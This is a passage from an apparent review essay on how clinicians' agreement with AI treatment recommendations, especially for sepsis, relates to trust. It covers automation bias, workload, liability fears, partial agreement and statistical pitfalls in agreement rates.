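Mismatches did not damage the trust of some clinicians, who treated the score as one piece of information among many and saw little harm in an occasional error. One physician recalled a yellow score that seemed to come from heavy charting for unrelated reasons, but still appreciated the prompt to look at the patient again.

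Seventeen interviews cannot establish how common or strong any of this is. None of the participants worked in intensive care, and all knew that the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have discouraged criticism. The effect could well be stronger for treatment recommendations, because clinicians have little besides their own judgment to compare the advice with. They can see whether a patient whom CONCERN marked red deteriorates, but later events seldom show whether fluid or norepinephrine was the better choice.

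### Reported trust and behaviour

*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) recorded both clinicians' trust ratings and their decisions. The participants were 59 registered nurses and nine physicians recruited through a paid online panel. Each read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation generated by a language model, and accepted or rejected the recommendation. On the same screen, they rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted the recommendation, how transparent it was and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of these three ratings. Participants then learned whether the recommendation was correct. The researchers had deliberately made 11 of the 21 wrong.

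Participants gave wrong recommendations trust scores about 0.8 points lower than correct ones, so they could to some extent tell them apart. They still accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50 percent), compared with 84 percent of correct ones. Overall, they accepted 66 percent of the recommendations, although fewer than half were correct.

Fear of blame cannot easily explain this, because the participants were anonymous and the patients were fictional. Participants gained ten points for accepting a correct recommendation or rejecting a wrong one, and lost ten for doing the opposite, so they had no incentive to accept everything. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that a wrong recommendation may seem plausible, save effort or be hard to check. Another possible explanation is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contradictory evidence.

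These averages do not establish that people accepted advice they distrusted. One group of 34 participants gave the first wrong recommendation an average trust score of 3.56, and 16 of them accepted it. That average could arise if those 16 gave it an average of 6 and the other 18 an average of 1.4, in which case behaviour would have followed trust closely. It could also arise if all 34 gave scores near 3.56 and about half accepted the advice anyway. Choudhury and colleagues did not test whether each person's trust score predicted that person's decision.

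The trust score also included the likelihood of acting on the advice, which is closer to an intention than an attitude. People who have just clicked "accept" will probably say they are likely to act, so the score and the decision should match more closely than attitude and behaviour usually do.

One of the two groups had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted its 50 missing decisions as rejections, so running out of time counted as rejecting the advice. The group's rejection rate for correct recommendations was 18 percent with the missing decisions included and 11 percent without them.

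The experiment was small, and the nurses in it judged diagnoses they would not usually make alone. It also did not record what participants would have chosen without the advice, so they may sometimes have accepted the advice without relying on it.

Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared physicians' attitudes and intentions case by case in *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*. Three physicians reviewed 315 cases with images, taken from sources such as medical exams and textbooks. OpenAI's o3 model had answered the cases as agentic AI, meaning it could use tools such as literature search and image analysis while working, and the physicians could inspect those steps. They compared its reasoning with that of the same model without tools and chose which they would trust, or rejected both. They then ranked the final answers from these two versions and an older model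 by how willing they would be to adopt them.

| Physician's view of the agentic reasoning | Answer ranked first | Answer ranked second | Answer ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred (265 cases) | 153 (57.7%) | 97 (36.6%) | 15 (5.7%) |
| Not preferred (50 cases) | 1 (2%) | 4 (8%) | 45 (90%) |

Trust in the reasoning and willingness to adopt the answer were clearly related, but a top ranking was a much better sign of trust than a lower ranking was of distrust. Physicians had preferred the agentic reasoning behind 153 of the 154 answers they ranked first, but also behind 112 (70 percent) of the 161 they ranked lower. The first result is less impressive than it seems, because physicians preferred the agentic reasoning in 84 percent of all cases.

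The ranking that Yan and colleagues call a measure of behavioural trust records an intention, which comes one step before action in Lee and See's chain from beliefs to behaviour. The physicians also had to rank one answer first even if all three were poor, and an answer ranked second may have been acceptable. The physicians did not record their own answers beforehand. They would probably find both the model's reasoning and its answer convincing when it reached a diagnosis they already favoured, and this alone could produce much of the correlation.

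Persuasive reasoning often led to a wrong answer. The model, since surpassed by newer ones, was right in only about 35 percent of these cases, so at least 155 of the 265 preferred lines of reasoning ended in a wrong answer. Explanations can also raise clinicians' confidence without changing how often they agree with the algorithm, as happened in one of the sepsis experiments.

### Time and workload

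Clinicians may also stop consulting software that they have no particular reason to distrust. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine*, of 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a hospital emergency department. One unit had SHAKED, a decision support program built on several language models. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the program fell from 68 to 30 percent over the study, and each additional hour on shift reduced the odds of opening it by 28 percent.

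Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A physician who opens the program for 60 percent of patients at the start of a shift has odds of 1.5. After four hours at this rate of decline, the odds are 1.5 × 0.72⁴, or about 0.40, which means the physician opens it for 29 percent of patients.

The decline over four weeks could reflect falling trust or fading novelty. Trust is a less likely explanation for the decline within a shift, because it would have to fall during each shift and recover before the next. Yesil attributes the pattern to fatigue, but crowding or a different mix of patients later in the shift could also produce it. Physicians did not abandon the program uniformly, and their odds of using it were about three times as high for radiology consultations.

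These figures describe how often physicians opened the program. As with unanswered recommendations, an agreement rate would depend on how researchers treated the unopened cases. If researchers count unopened cases as disagreements, physicians who were too busy to open the program appear to distrust it. If they compare the program's output with every decision, the rate combines agreement by physicians who saw the output with agreement by those who didn't.

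A heavy workload can also increase reliance. Clinicians in the CONCERN interviews expected to depend more on such a program at night, when they look after more patients and know them less well. The effect on agreement probably depends on whether following the recommendation is quicker than deciding without it. Time pressure will tend to raise agreement if the recommended dose is already on the order form, but will tend to reduce the recommendation's influence if physicians have to open a separate program.

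### Alerts and overrides

Alerts are a more familiar kind of decision support. When a physician orders a drug, for example, the hospital's software may display a warning about an allergy or an interaction with another drug. The physician can change the order or override the alert by dismissing it and continuing. Physicians override a large share of these alerts, often most of them. The override rate is roughly the reverse of an agreement rate, but a high override rate does not necessarily mean that clinicians distrust the software.

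Most drug interaction alerts may not call for a change in treatment. Suppose only 10 of every 100 alerts concern a patient at real risk. The rest may involve a combination the patient has taken safely for years, or a risk the physician is already managing with regular blood tests. A physician who responds perfectly will override 90 percent of these alerts. If half of the alerts had deserved a response, the same override rate would include at least 40 mistakes per 100 alerts. To tell these situations apart, reviewers have to examine the charts and judge whether each override was appropriate for that patient.

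Accepting an alert does not prove trust. Some systems do not let physicians continue until they change the order, so physicians may comply with a warning they consider pointless. Others prompt physicians to justify overriding the alert in writing, which may take longer than choosing a different drug.

Poor alerts can eventually reduce trust as well. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (2026) lists alert fatigue, distrust and disrupted workflow as reasons hospitals have struggled to get clinicians to adopt AI tools in acute care. Clinicians develop alert fatigue when they see so many unhelpful warnings that they stop paying attention to them. Overrides are then some evidence of low trust, but that low trust may be an accurate response to bad alerts. Physicians who dismiss alerts without reading them will also miss the few that matter.

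### Fear of blame

A clinician may also agree with software because disagreeing would look worse if the patient were harmed. A study led by Brown University researchers tested part of this idea by asking more than 1,300 members of the public to act as jurors in invented malpractice suits. In one of the two cases, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56 percent of participants sided with the plaintiff when the description did not mention AI, compared with half when an AI program had also missed the bleed (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

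*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that 72.9 percent of participants sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist missed a bleed that the program had found. The share was about 23 percentage points lower when the program had also missed the bleed, although the radiologist's mistake was the same. In a second case, 78.7 percent sided with the plaintiff when the radiologist missed a lung cancer that the program had detected.

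When both the radiologist and the program had missed the bleed, the share of participants who sided with the plaintiff fell from half to a third when they knew how often the program's negative results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, the lead researcher, suggested that people tend to assume AI gets everything right.

These results give radiologists a reason to agree with a positive finding that they doubt. If they order a follow-up scan and find nothing, the patient bears some cost and anxiety, but a lawsuit is less likely. If they dismiss the finding and the patient does have a bleed, the program's output becomes evidence against them. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said that such incentives discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. A researcher who counted the follow-up scan as agreement could not tell that the radiologist had ordered it to avoid a lawsuit.

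Radiologists may face less of this pressure if they read a scan before seeing the program's finding and again afterward. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes a later experiment with 282 mock jurors, in which the program again found a bleed that the radiologist missed. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the program's finding already available, nearly 75 percent of participants decided that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care. This fell to 53 percent when the radiologist had read it both before and after receiving the finding. Reading twice also gives researchers more information, because it produces a judgment made without the program's finding. But it takes longer, and hospitals often buy such software to save time.

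Treatment advice may create similar incentives. In an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, the physician either accepted or rejected AI advice to give standard or nonstandard care. According to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*, the researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give nonstandard care are probably safer from lawsuits than many people think. In sepsis, a jury would have more trouble deciding whether the physician had made a mistake. But if the patient died, the record could show that the physician gave more fluid after the software recommended norepinephrine.

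All three experiments measured the opinions of people reading about imaginary cases. AJMC (2026), a health care publication, notes that the two-reading experiment cannot predict real outcomes, and courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice. More importantly for the agreement rate, the participants were jurors rather than doctors, so the experiments show that doctors have a reason to fear disagreeing with AI, but not how often this fear changes what they do. Doctors' organisations take the risk seriously. Bettelheim reports that in November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients.

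### Reputation among colleagues

Concern about reputation can push clinicians the other way. In *Peer perceptions of clinicians using generative AI in medical decision-making*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) asked 276 clinicians at Johns Hopkins hospitals to evaluate a fictional physician who prescribed a new drug for a patient with diabetes. Each participant read one of three versions. One didn't mention AI, and in the other two the physician used generative AI either as the main decision aid or to verify the decision.

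| How the physician used AI | Clinical skill (1–7) | Overall competence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 5.93 | 5.99 |
| To verify the decision | 4.99 | 4.94 |
| As the main aid in the decision | 3.79 | 3.71 |

Participants rated the physician who used AI as the main aid more than two points lower in skill than the one who didn't use it, though both recommended the same drug. Yet on average they rated the technology slightly above the midpoint of the scale for ensuring accurate assessments, and rated a version customised for their own institution higher. A clinician could therefore trust an AI program but still avoid relying on it where colleagues would notice.

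The ratings for verification suggest that physicians who want to protect their reputation may prefer a compromise in which they decide first and consult the software afterwards. They may then be reluctant to change their decision, which would lower the switching rate even among physicians who think the software is good.

Yang and colleagues surveyed volunteers in one health system in 2024, using a single scenario. Attitudes may have changed since then as AI has become more common. The survey measured how clinicians judge a colleague, but did not observe whether anyone avoided AI as a result. Sepsis software that a hospital installs for everyone may carry less stigma than a program a physician chooses to consult.

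Concerns about blame and reputation can affect agreement in opposite directions, depending on what other people can observe. Physicians have a reason to agree if the chart records every recommendation they reject, but when they discuss a case with senior colleagues, they have a reason to be seen deciding independently. Two hospitals whose staff have the same attitudes toward the same software could report different agreement rates because they document and discuss decisions differently.

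### The case for measuring behaviour

Despite these problems, agreement has some advantages over asking clinicians about trust. It is easy to record and reflects choices that affect patients, whereas clinicians can give any answer on a questionnaire without risk. They may also give flattering answers to researchers who built the software, as the CONCERN team acknowledged about its own interviews.

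Questionnaires also have technical weaknesses. In Choudhury and colleagues' experiment, 12 percent of the trust scores were at the maximum of 7, so they could not rise further. Participants' initial general trust in AI did not clearly predict their trust in individual recommendations once the researchers accounted for other characteristics, such as the intention to use AI. A survey of attitudes toward AI is therefore a doubtful substitute for observing how clinicians respond to particular advice.

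Agreement data are best used to look for changes under fixed conditions. A single agreement rate reflects trust together with habit, workload, fear of blame and everything else that affects a decision. Influences that stay the same from month to month cannot explain a change in the rate. To attribute a change to trust, the software, the mix of patients, the definition of a match, the way the screen presents the advice and how often clinicians would agree with the algorithm without seeing its advice would also have to stay the same.

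Suppose unaided agreement in an intensive care unit is 50 percent and physicians switch to the software's recommendation in 30 percent of the remaining cases, so the final agreement rate is 65 percent. They then learn that the software made a serious error at another hospital. Over the next month, the switching rate falls to 15 percent and the agreement rate to 57.5 percent. In a similar unit where nobody has heard about the error, agreement stays at 65 percent. Lower trust plausibly explains the difference, though we could not have inferred much from either agreement rate alone.

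Fear of blame could still explain part of the drop in agreement, because following software with a known error may have become harder to defend. Asking clinicians in both units anonymously about their trust, before and after the news, would help separate fear of blame from loss of trust. If reported trust fell only in the unit that heard about the error, the drop in agreement would be much stronger evidence of a change in trust.

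## Partial agreement in the sepsis experiments

Physicians treating sepsis often partially agree with a recommendation, meaning they adopt one part of it, or a similar action, but not the whole. They may start the recommended norepinephrine but also give fluid, or accept the whole plan but wait two hours before acting on it. An agreement rate doesn't capture this, since it counts each recommendation as either followed or not. Partial agreement also makes it harder to infer trust from agreement, because a physician who takes the advice seriously and adjusts it can look the same in the data as one who never read it.

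### Twenty-four clinicians and four patients

Sivaraman and colleagues described this behaviour in a 2023 study of 24 intensive care clinicians from a large academic hospital system in the eastern United States. Fifteen were attending physicians, the most senior doctors in the unit. The others were three fellows in training and six advanced practice providers, who are not physicians but make many of the same treatment decisions. In video calls of 20 to 50 minutes, each clinician reviewed the records of four real patients and thought aloud while choosing a treatment.

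The advice came from a version of the AI Clinician that the researchers had retrained on newer records. They picked moments when its recommendation differed from what clinicians had most often done for patients in the same state. This tested how clinicians respond to advice that conflicts with their judgment, but the study cannot show how often they would agree with the AI Clinician in ordinary use.

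Participants could start or increase each drug, stop or reduce it, or leave it unchanged. To be in full agreement, they had to make the same choice as the software for both drugs, but the doses could differ. One participant compared the software's recommendation of 75 mL of fluid over four hours to "sprinkling water on her". A clinician who gave a litre instead would still have counted as agreeing with the fluid recommendation.

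Each participant saw four displays in a fixed order, one per patient:

1. No recommendation.
2. A recommendation in plain text.
3. The recommendation with a chart of the five measurements that most influenced how the software classified the patient.
4. The recommendation with a chart of five possible treatments, showing the software's score for each and how often clinicians had chosen it.

The order of the patients was random, so each patient could appear with any display.

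Clinicians' decisions fully matched the recommendation 33 percent of the time when they had not seen it, and about 42 percent when they had, whichever display they used. With 24 decisions per display, that is eight matches versus ten. The explanations had more effect on opinions than on decisions. On a 7-point scale, participants rated the advice 0.83 points more useful with the chart of measurements than in plain text. Some of that increase could reflect growing familiarity with the software, since everyone saw the plain text first.

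*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a similar result for doses. Among 86 intensive care doctors, AI advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour compared with no advice, and advice with an explanation shifted them by 85 mL. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the advice more closely. Doctors with a favourable attitude toward AI did not clearly follow it more closely either, which is further reason to doubt that agreement reflects general trust in AI.

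Even the 42 percent rate of full agreement in the think-aloud study overstates the software's influence. In two of the four cases, the software recommended what most attending physicians chose without seeing its advice. Clinicians who saw the advice fully agreed with it in about 30 of 72 decisions, and about 24 of those 30 also matched the attendings' usual choice.

The advice may also have changed decisions without producing agreement. Clinicians matched the attendings' usual choice in 63 percent of decisions without advice and 50 percent with it, a drop that was not statistically significant. Of the 36 decisions that differed from the usual choice after advice, only six fully matched the software's recommendation. The drop still led Sivaraman and colleagues to look for other kinds of influence in the transcripts.

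### Ignoring, negotiating, considering and trusting

The researchers identified four patterns of behaviour from what participants said while deciding. The counts in the table cover the three decisions that each clinician made with advice.

| Pattern | Clinicians | Decisions not influenced | Decisions partly influenced | Decisions fully changed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
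| Negotiate | 12 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Consider | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Trust | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The seven clinicians in the "ignore" group relied on their own assessment throughout. One said the software had made them think more about starting vasopressors, but it did not change their decision. A yes-or-no measure would still count any coincidental matches in this group as agreement.

The largest group negotiated with the advice. One clinician decided to start a vasopressor as recommended, then noticed the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some too. Another already agreed with the general plan and was willing to let the software set the amount of fluid, as "one less decision that I have to tax myself" with. A third did not object to a small dose of norepinephrine but wanted to give fluid first and wait a couple of hours.

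A yes-or-no measure would count the first clinician as disagreeing, even though half of the treatment came from the software. It would count the second as agreeing, but only on the general plan, and would miss the software's contribution to the dose. The third could count either way, depending on when the researcher checked the chart.

A yes-or-no measure best fits the three clinicians in the "consider" group, who either adopted the advice completely or decided alone. One was ambivalent about a patient with slightly low blood pressure and followed the software, but rejected its vasopressor dose outright for another patient. The three clinicians were willing to hand over the whole decision when they were unsure, but because they adopted the advice in three of nine decisions, their trust could look weak. The measure would also count as agreement any of the other six decisions that matched the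 advice by coincidence.

The two clinicians in the "trust" group accepted some part of the advice every time, but fully changed their decision to match it only half the time. If only full matches count as agreement, the participants most willing to depend on the software could appear to reject half of its advice.

The advice influenced 27 of the 72 decisions, 15 of them only in part. At most 12 of the roughly 30 full matches came from clinicians who had changed their whole decision. These counts depend on what participants said aloud, so they miss any influence that nobody mentioned. Groups of two or three people are also too small to show how common a pattern is.

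The clinicians who negotiated rated the advice 4.6 out of 7 for usefulness on average, and the others rated it 2.8. Greater trust would not necessarily end negotiation, because some participants said that a credible trial would make them more willing to trust the software but still expected to use their own judgment in individual cases.

### Different reasons for the same answer

Sivaraman and colleagues examined this reasoning more closely in a later think-aloud study, in which 25 critical care fellows used several kinds of AI display on four complex sepsis cases. The researchers distinguished confirmation, in which the software supports a plan the physician already has, from acceptance, in which a physician without a plan adopts the software's. For one patient, all six physicians who saw a direct recommendation to gradually stop the second vasopressor accepted it. Agreement was therefore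 100 percent, but the plan also matched what most participants thought when they had other displays or none. Physicians rarely accepted advice that conflicted with their first assessment.

Disagreement could also be productive. One physician rejected a recommendation to withhold both fluid and vasopressors from a patient with liver disease. While explaining why the patient needed vasopressors, the physician thought of a possible diagnosis, hepatorenal syndrome, which is a form of kidney failure caused by liver disease. In an agreement rate, this case would count only as a rejection.

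An AI display could change what physicians did just by mentioning a treatment. Every AI display for one patient mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw one of these displays, 12 considered diuretics and nine gave them, whereas only one of the six without AI considered them. Some of the displays recommended no particular treatment, so they could influence a physician's decision without offering a recommendation to agree with.

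### A randomised experiment with scored decisions

Neither think-aloud study could show whether partial agreement led to better treatment. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this with 228 American critical care physicians. Their software, which was not the AI Clinician, found the 100 past patients most similar to the current one, compared in-hospital death rates after each treatment, and favoured the treatment with the lowest rate.

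The researchers chose six complex cases, the kind in which the software had performed worse on old records. Before the experiment, five sepsis specialists scored every available treatment for each case from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), without seeing the software's advice. The treatments with the highest score in each case counted as optimal. Each case had between one and four optimal treatments.

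Physicians had 14 to 16 treatments to choose from in each case. A few were conditional, such as giving a small amount of fluid and starting a vasopressor only if the patient did not respond. The software could not recommend a conditional plan, so a physician who chose one could never fully agree with the software's recommendation.

Each physician was randomly assigned to receive advice in one of three formats: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each made four to six decisions, one of them without advice, and 47.1 percent of the choices made without advice were optimal. For the two list formats, agreement in the table means choosing one of the options to consider, or choosing anything other than the options to avoid.

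| Format | Agreement without advice | Agreement with advice | Optimal choices with advice | Optimal choices if always followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single recommendation | 8.0% | 26.8% | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 15.6% | 38.5% | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 89.8% | 95.4% | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than the 31.8 percent they would have reached by always following it. But physicians who never saw the advice also beat that figure, with 47.1 percent. The gain over this group was about nine percentage points and not statistically significant (p = 0.077), nor was it significant in the preregistered analysis, which used the full 7-point scores. The experiment therefore did not establish that the software improved decisions, although a single recommendation did lead to better decisions than a list of options to avoid (p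 = 0.002).

Ranking the formats by agreement reverses their order by decision quality, so a hospital that chose the format with the highest agreement rate would have picked the one with the fewest optimal decisions. This doesn't mean that agreement made decisions worse, since avoiding a few bad options is much easier than picking the one recommended treatment out of about 15.

### Advice adaptation

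The single recommendation raised exact matches from 8.0 to 26.8 percent. The starting rate was barely above chance, since random picks from 14 to 16 treatments would match 6 or 7 percent of the time. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, so physicians seem to have adopted some that they should have rejected.

Physicians were more selective about treatments close to the recommendation. The researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluid options along one side and vasopressor options along the other. They called a treatment adjacent if it matched the recommendation for one drug and was one step away for the other. When the advice was good, physicians chose adjacent treatments less often with it (21.3 percent) than without it (48.7 percent), probably in part because they moved to the recommended treatment. When the advice was poor, they chose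 adjacent treatments more often with it (38.8 percent) than without it (25.5 percent).

When the advice was poor, the odds of being optimal were also about 48 times as high for adjacent choices as for more distant ones, although the 95 percent confidence interval was wide (14 to 173).

Sivaraman and colleagues call this behaviour advice adaptation. They suggest that a physician who sees a conflicting recommendation reassesses the patient, then moves toward the advice without adopting all of it. The physician in the opening example might reach the compromise of norepinephrine and 250 mL of fluid this way. A strict measure would count this as disagreement, even if the advice had prompted the physician to start the drug.

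Physicians' comments offer some support for this explanation. Seven wrote that the advice had made them think harder about the case, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. One felt "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". Physicians who saw a single recommendation were also more likely to report that it had made them second-guess their plan.

The evidence for advice adaptation is tentative. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data. The rise in adjacent choices under poor advice was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), though the difference between the shifts under good and poor advice was significant. Physicians also did not record a plan for each case before seeing the advice, so a physician who chose an adjacent treatment might have moved toward the recommendation or might have preferred that treatment from the start.

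The 48-fold difference in odds shows that the specialists' preferred treatments in these cases often lay one step from the software's poor recommendations. A physician who chose one of those preferred treatments without advice would have scored just as well. In other cases, a treatment one step from a bad recommendation might still be bad.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, some of the advice was deliberately unsafe. Physicians would have stopped the software from automatically giving 83 percent of the unsafe doses, compared with 29 percent of the safe ones. But when they revised their own doses, the weight they gave the advice did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. Physicians may therefore reject an unsafe recommendation and still move their own prescription toward it.

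Common measures of appropriate reliance have no category for partial agreement. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance (agreeing with incorrect advice) and eight measured under-reliance (neglecting correct advice). A physician who improves a poor recommendation by changing one part of it would count as having rejected it.

### How often did physicians switch?

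Both experiments reported agreement with advice (A) and without it (a), so we can estimate the switching rate as (A − a) ÷ (1 − a) if we assume that no decision moved away from the advice. For the 2023 study and the single recommendation in the 2026 experiment, this gives

2023: (0.42 − 0.33) ÷ (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.13

2026: (0.268 − 0.080) ÷ (1 − 0.080) ≈ 0.20

The 2026 experiment had a lower agreement rate than the 2023 study but a higher switching rate. In the 2023 study, about 33 of the 42 percentage points of agreement would probably have occurred without the advice, compared with 8 of about 27 in the 2026 experiment.

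The 2023 estimate is fragile because it rests on only eight unaided matches in 24 decisions. With one more match, the switching rate would have been about 7 percent, and with one fewer, about 18 percent. Every unaided decision also came first in the session, before participants had practiced the task.

Some clinicians may also have moved away from the advice. If one in ten initially matching decisions in the 2023 study had changed in this way, about 18 percent of the initially differing decisions would have had to switch to the advice to produce the same final agreement. The transcripts also suggest a somewhat higher switching rate. If 12 of the 30 full matches came from changed decisions, the other 18 matched from the start, so 54 of the 72 decisions initially differed, and 12 of those 54, or 22 percent, switched.

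Clinicians can also move toward the advice for some patients and away from it for others, so that the changes cancel out in an average. Berger and colleagues partly avoid this by estimating each case separately. With only four or six cases, though, an average also depends heavily on which patients the researchers chose.

The two switching rates are not directly comparable either, because the studies used different software, patients and definitions of a match. Participants in 2023 chose among four to six broad actions per patient, so they were more likely to match by chance than the physicians in 2026, who chose from 14 to 16 treatments. The same decisions in the 2026 experiment imply a switching rate of 32 percent instead of 20 if adjacent treatments also count as matches, because agreement then rises from 41.3 percent without advice to 60.0 percent with it.

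### The case against measuring reliance

Between the two experiments, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues argued in *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) that researchers depend too much on four measures of clinical AI: trust, reliance, acceptance and performance ("TRAP"). They objected that studies using these measures usually assume that the clinician and the software perform the same task, and that the clinician either accepts or rejects the software's answer.

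They first argue that reliance is not a yes-or-no decision, and their main example is the negotiating clinicians. They also point out that software may have a different role in a hospital than in an experiment. A sepsis recommendation that physicians find helpful while they are deciding would be of little use if it appeared only after they had ordered the treatment.

The software's task may be only a small part of what the clinician is trying to do. An incorrect diagnosis can mislead a physician, but it can also prompt a test that helps the patient. In the 2023 study, one participant said that if the software disagreed about fluid, they would go to the bedside, raise the patient's legs and use ultrasound to see whether more fluid was likely to help. Neither agreement nor disagreement describes that response well. Clinicians may also use software for purposes its designers did not plan, such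 as justifying a decision to colleagues with its explanations.

Sivaraman and colleagues accept that these measures can be meaningful in some simple scenarios, and recommend making experiments more like real clinical work. An agreement rate is easier to interpret if a program only has to detect whether an X-ray shows a fracture, because there is little room for partial agreement and someone can later establish the right answer. In sepsis, clinicians can partly agree with a recommended dose of fluid or vasopressor, and no one can later establish what the right dose was.

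Their argument is convincing about acceptance but weaker about performance. The 2026 experiment, which shared two researchers with the position paper, used performance as its main outcome, measured by how often physicians chose an optimal treatment. Without the specialists' scores, nobody could have told whether physicians who adapted the advice improved it or made it worse.

Researchers also need such a measure to weigh the less direct benefits against the drawbacks. A physician who reconsiders a plan because of advice may catch a mistake, but may also lose time and come to doubt a sound plan. In the 2023 study, participants rated cases about one point harder on a 7-point scale when they saw the software's chart of alternative treatments than when they had no AI.

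## How agreement varies with the patient's condition

The sepsis experiments used a few cases chosen to be difficult. Most treatment decisions in an intensive care unit are easier, so a single agreement rate for the whole unit mostly reflects easy decisions. That rate can be high even if clinicians rarely agree with the software on the hardest decisions.

### Agreement within a patient state

The agreement rate within a patient state is the share of decisions in that state that match the recommendation. The overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in all the states:

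A = Σ wᵢ × Aᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the agreement rate in state *i*, and wᵢ is the share of all decisions that clinicians made in that state. Suppose clinicians make 1,000 decisions in a month, and a researcher sorts the patient states into three groups:

| Patients | Decisions | Agreement | Matches | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 800 | 95% | 760 | 40 |
| Intermediate | 150 | 60% | 90 | 60 |
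| Complex | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 86% | 860 | 140 |

The overall agreement rate of 86 percent is more than four times the rate for complex patients. If clinicians never agreed with the software about complex patients, the overall rate would fall by only one point, to 85 percent.

Differences in the mix of patients can also make comparisons between hospitals misleading. Suppose a second hospital makes 500 decisions about stable patients, 300 about intermediate ones and 200 about complex ones. Its clinicians agree with the software more often than the first hospital's in every group, at 97, 65 and 30 percent. Its overall rate is still lower, at 74 percent, because a larger share of its decisions are about complex patients. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Someone who saw only the two overall rates might conclude that clinicians at the second hospital trusted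 the software less.

Averaging over time can also hide disagreement. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge this problem in one of their comparisons, which used the average gap between the dose each patient received and the dose the AI Clinician recommended. A patient who received a litre more fluid than recommended and later a litre less counted as having received the recommended treatment.

### States where one action dominates

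For patients in many conditions, nearly every clinician makes the same decision, which for vasopressors is usually to give none. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained a program on 21,189 intensive care stays. Zero was the most common vasopressor dose both in the records and among the program's recommendations. Clinicians gave vasopressors mainly to patients in septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. In many cases where a clinician's vasopressor dose matches the recommended dose, both are therefore likely to be zero.

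Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment*, studied intensive care patients with low blood pressure. Even among these patients, clinicians gave neither fluid nor a vasopressor in about 80 percent of the hourly records. A program that always recommended neither would therefore have agreed with clinicians about 80 percent of the time.

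Zhang and colleagues argued that old records can support a recommendation only where clinicians have treated similar patients differently, because otherwise there is no real alternative to compare. For each moment in a patient's care, they looked up similar moments in the records and counted how many patients had received no treatment, fluid, a vasopressor or both. They called the moment a decision point if at least 20 similar patients had received one treatment and at least 20 had received another.

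An agreement rate limited to decision points would be more informative than an overall rate, because software could not raise it by recommending what everyone already does. But the limited rate could still include some easy decisions. If 980 similar patients had received no treatment and 20 had received fluid, the moment would count as a decision point even though clinicians were nearly unanimous.

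Software can also disagree with clinicians in states where clinicians agree with one another. Critics of the AI Clinician pointed out that nearly two-thirds of patients had never received a vasopressor, and concluded that these patients had no need for the software. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the critics were treating doctors' decisions as the gold standard. Their software favoured a low dose of vasopressor for more patients, including some who were not in shock. A program like this could have low vasopressor agreement even among fairly stable patients, because high agreement is automatic only if the software and clinicians share the same default.

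### Disagreement among clinicians

If clinicians disagree with one another, no single recommendation can match them all. Suppose that in one state 40 percent of clinicians give only fluid, 35 percent give only norepinephrine and 25 percent give both. Software that makes the same recommendation for every patient in this state can reach an unaided agreement of at most 40 percent, by recommending fluid. If it recommends norepinephrine, the rate is 35 percent, even if norepinephrine is the best treatment.

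Clinicians treating a patient in this state agree with the software 40 percent of the time, but two clinicians chosen at random would pick the same treatment only 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 34.5 percent of the time. This second figure is a fairer comparison for the software than 100 percent.

The ceiling applies only to unaided agreement. If 20 percent of the clinicians who had planned something else switched to fluid after seeing the recommendation, and nobody switched away from fluid, agreement would rise to 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.20 = 52 percent. A rate above the ceiling is therefore a sign that the software influenced decisions, provided the patients and clinicians are comparable.

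Clinicians can differ widely over how to treat complex patients. In the 2026 randomised experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians who had seen no advice chose between them an average of 7.7 different treatments per case, out of 14 to 16 available.

Some of this disagreement may start with the diagnosis. Sepsis, blood loss and a failing heart can all cause shock, in which the organs receive too little blood. Fluid can help a patient who has lost blood but harm one whose heart is failing, so clinicians who disagree about the cause may also disagree about treatment.

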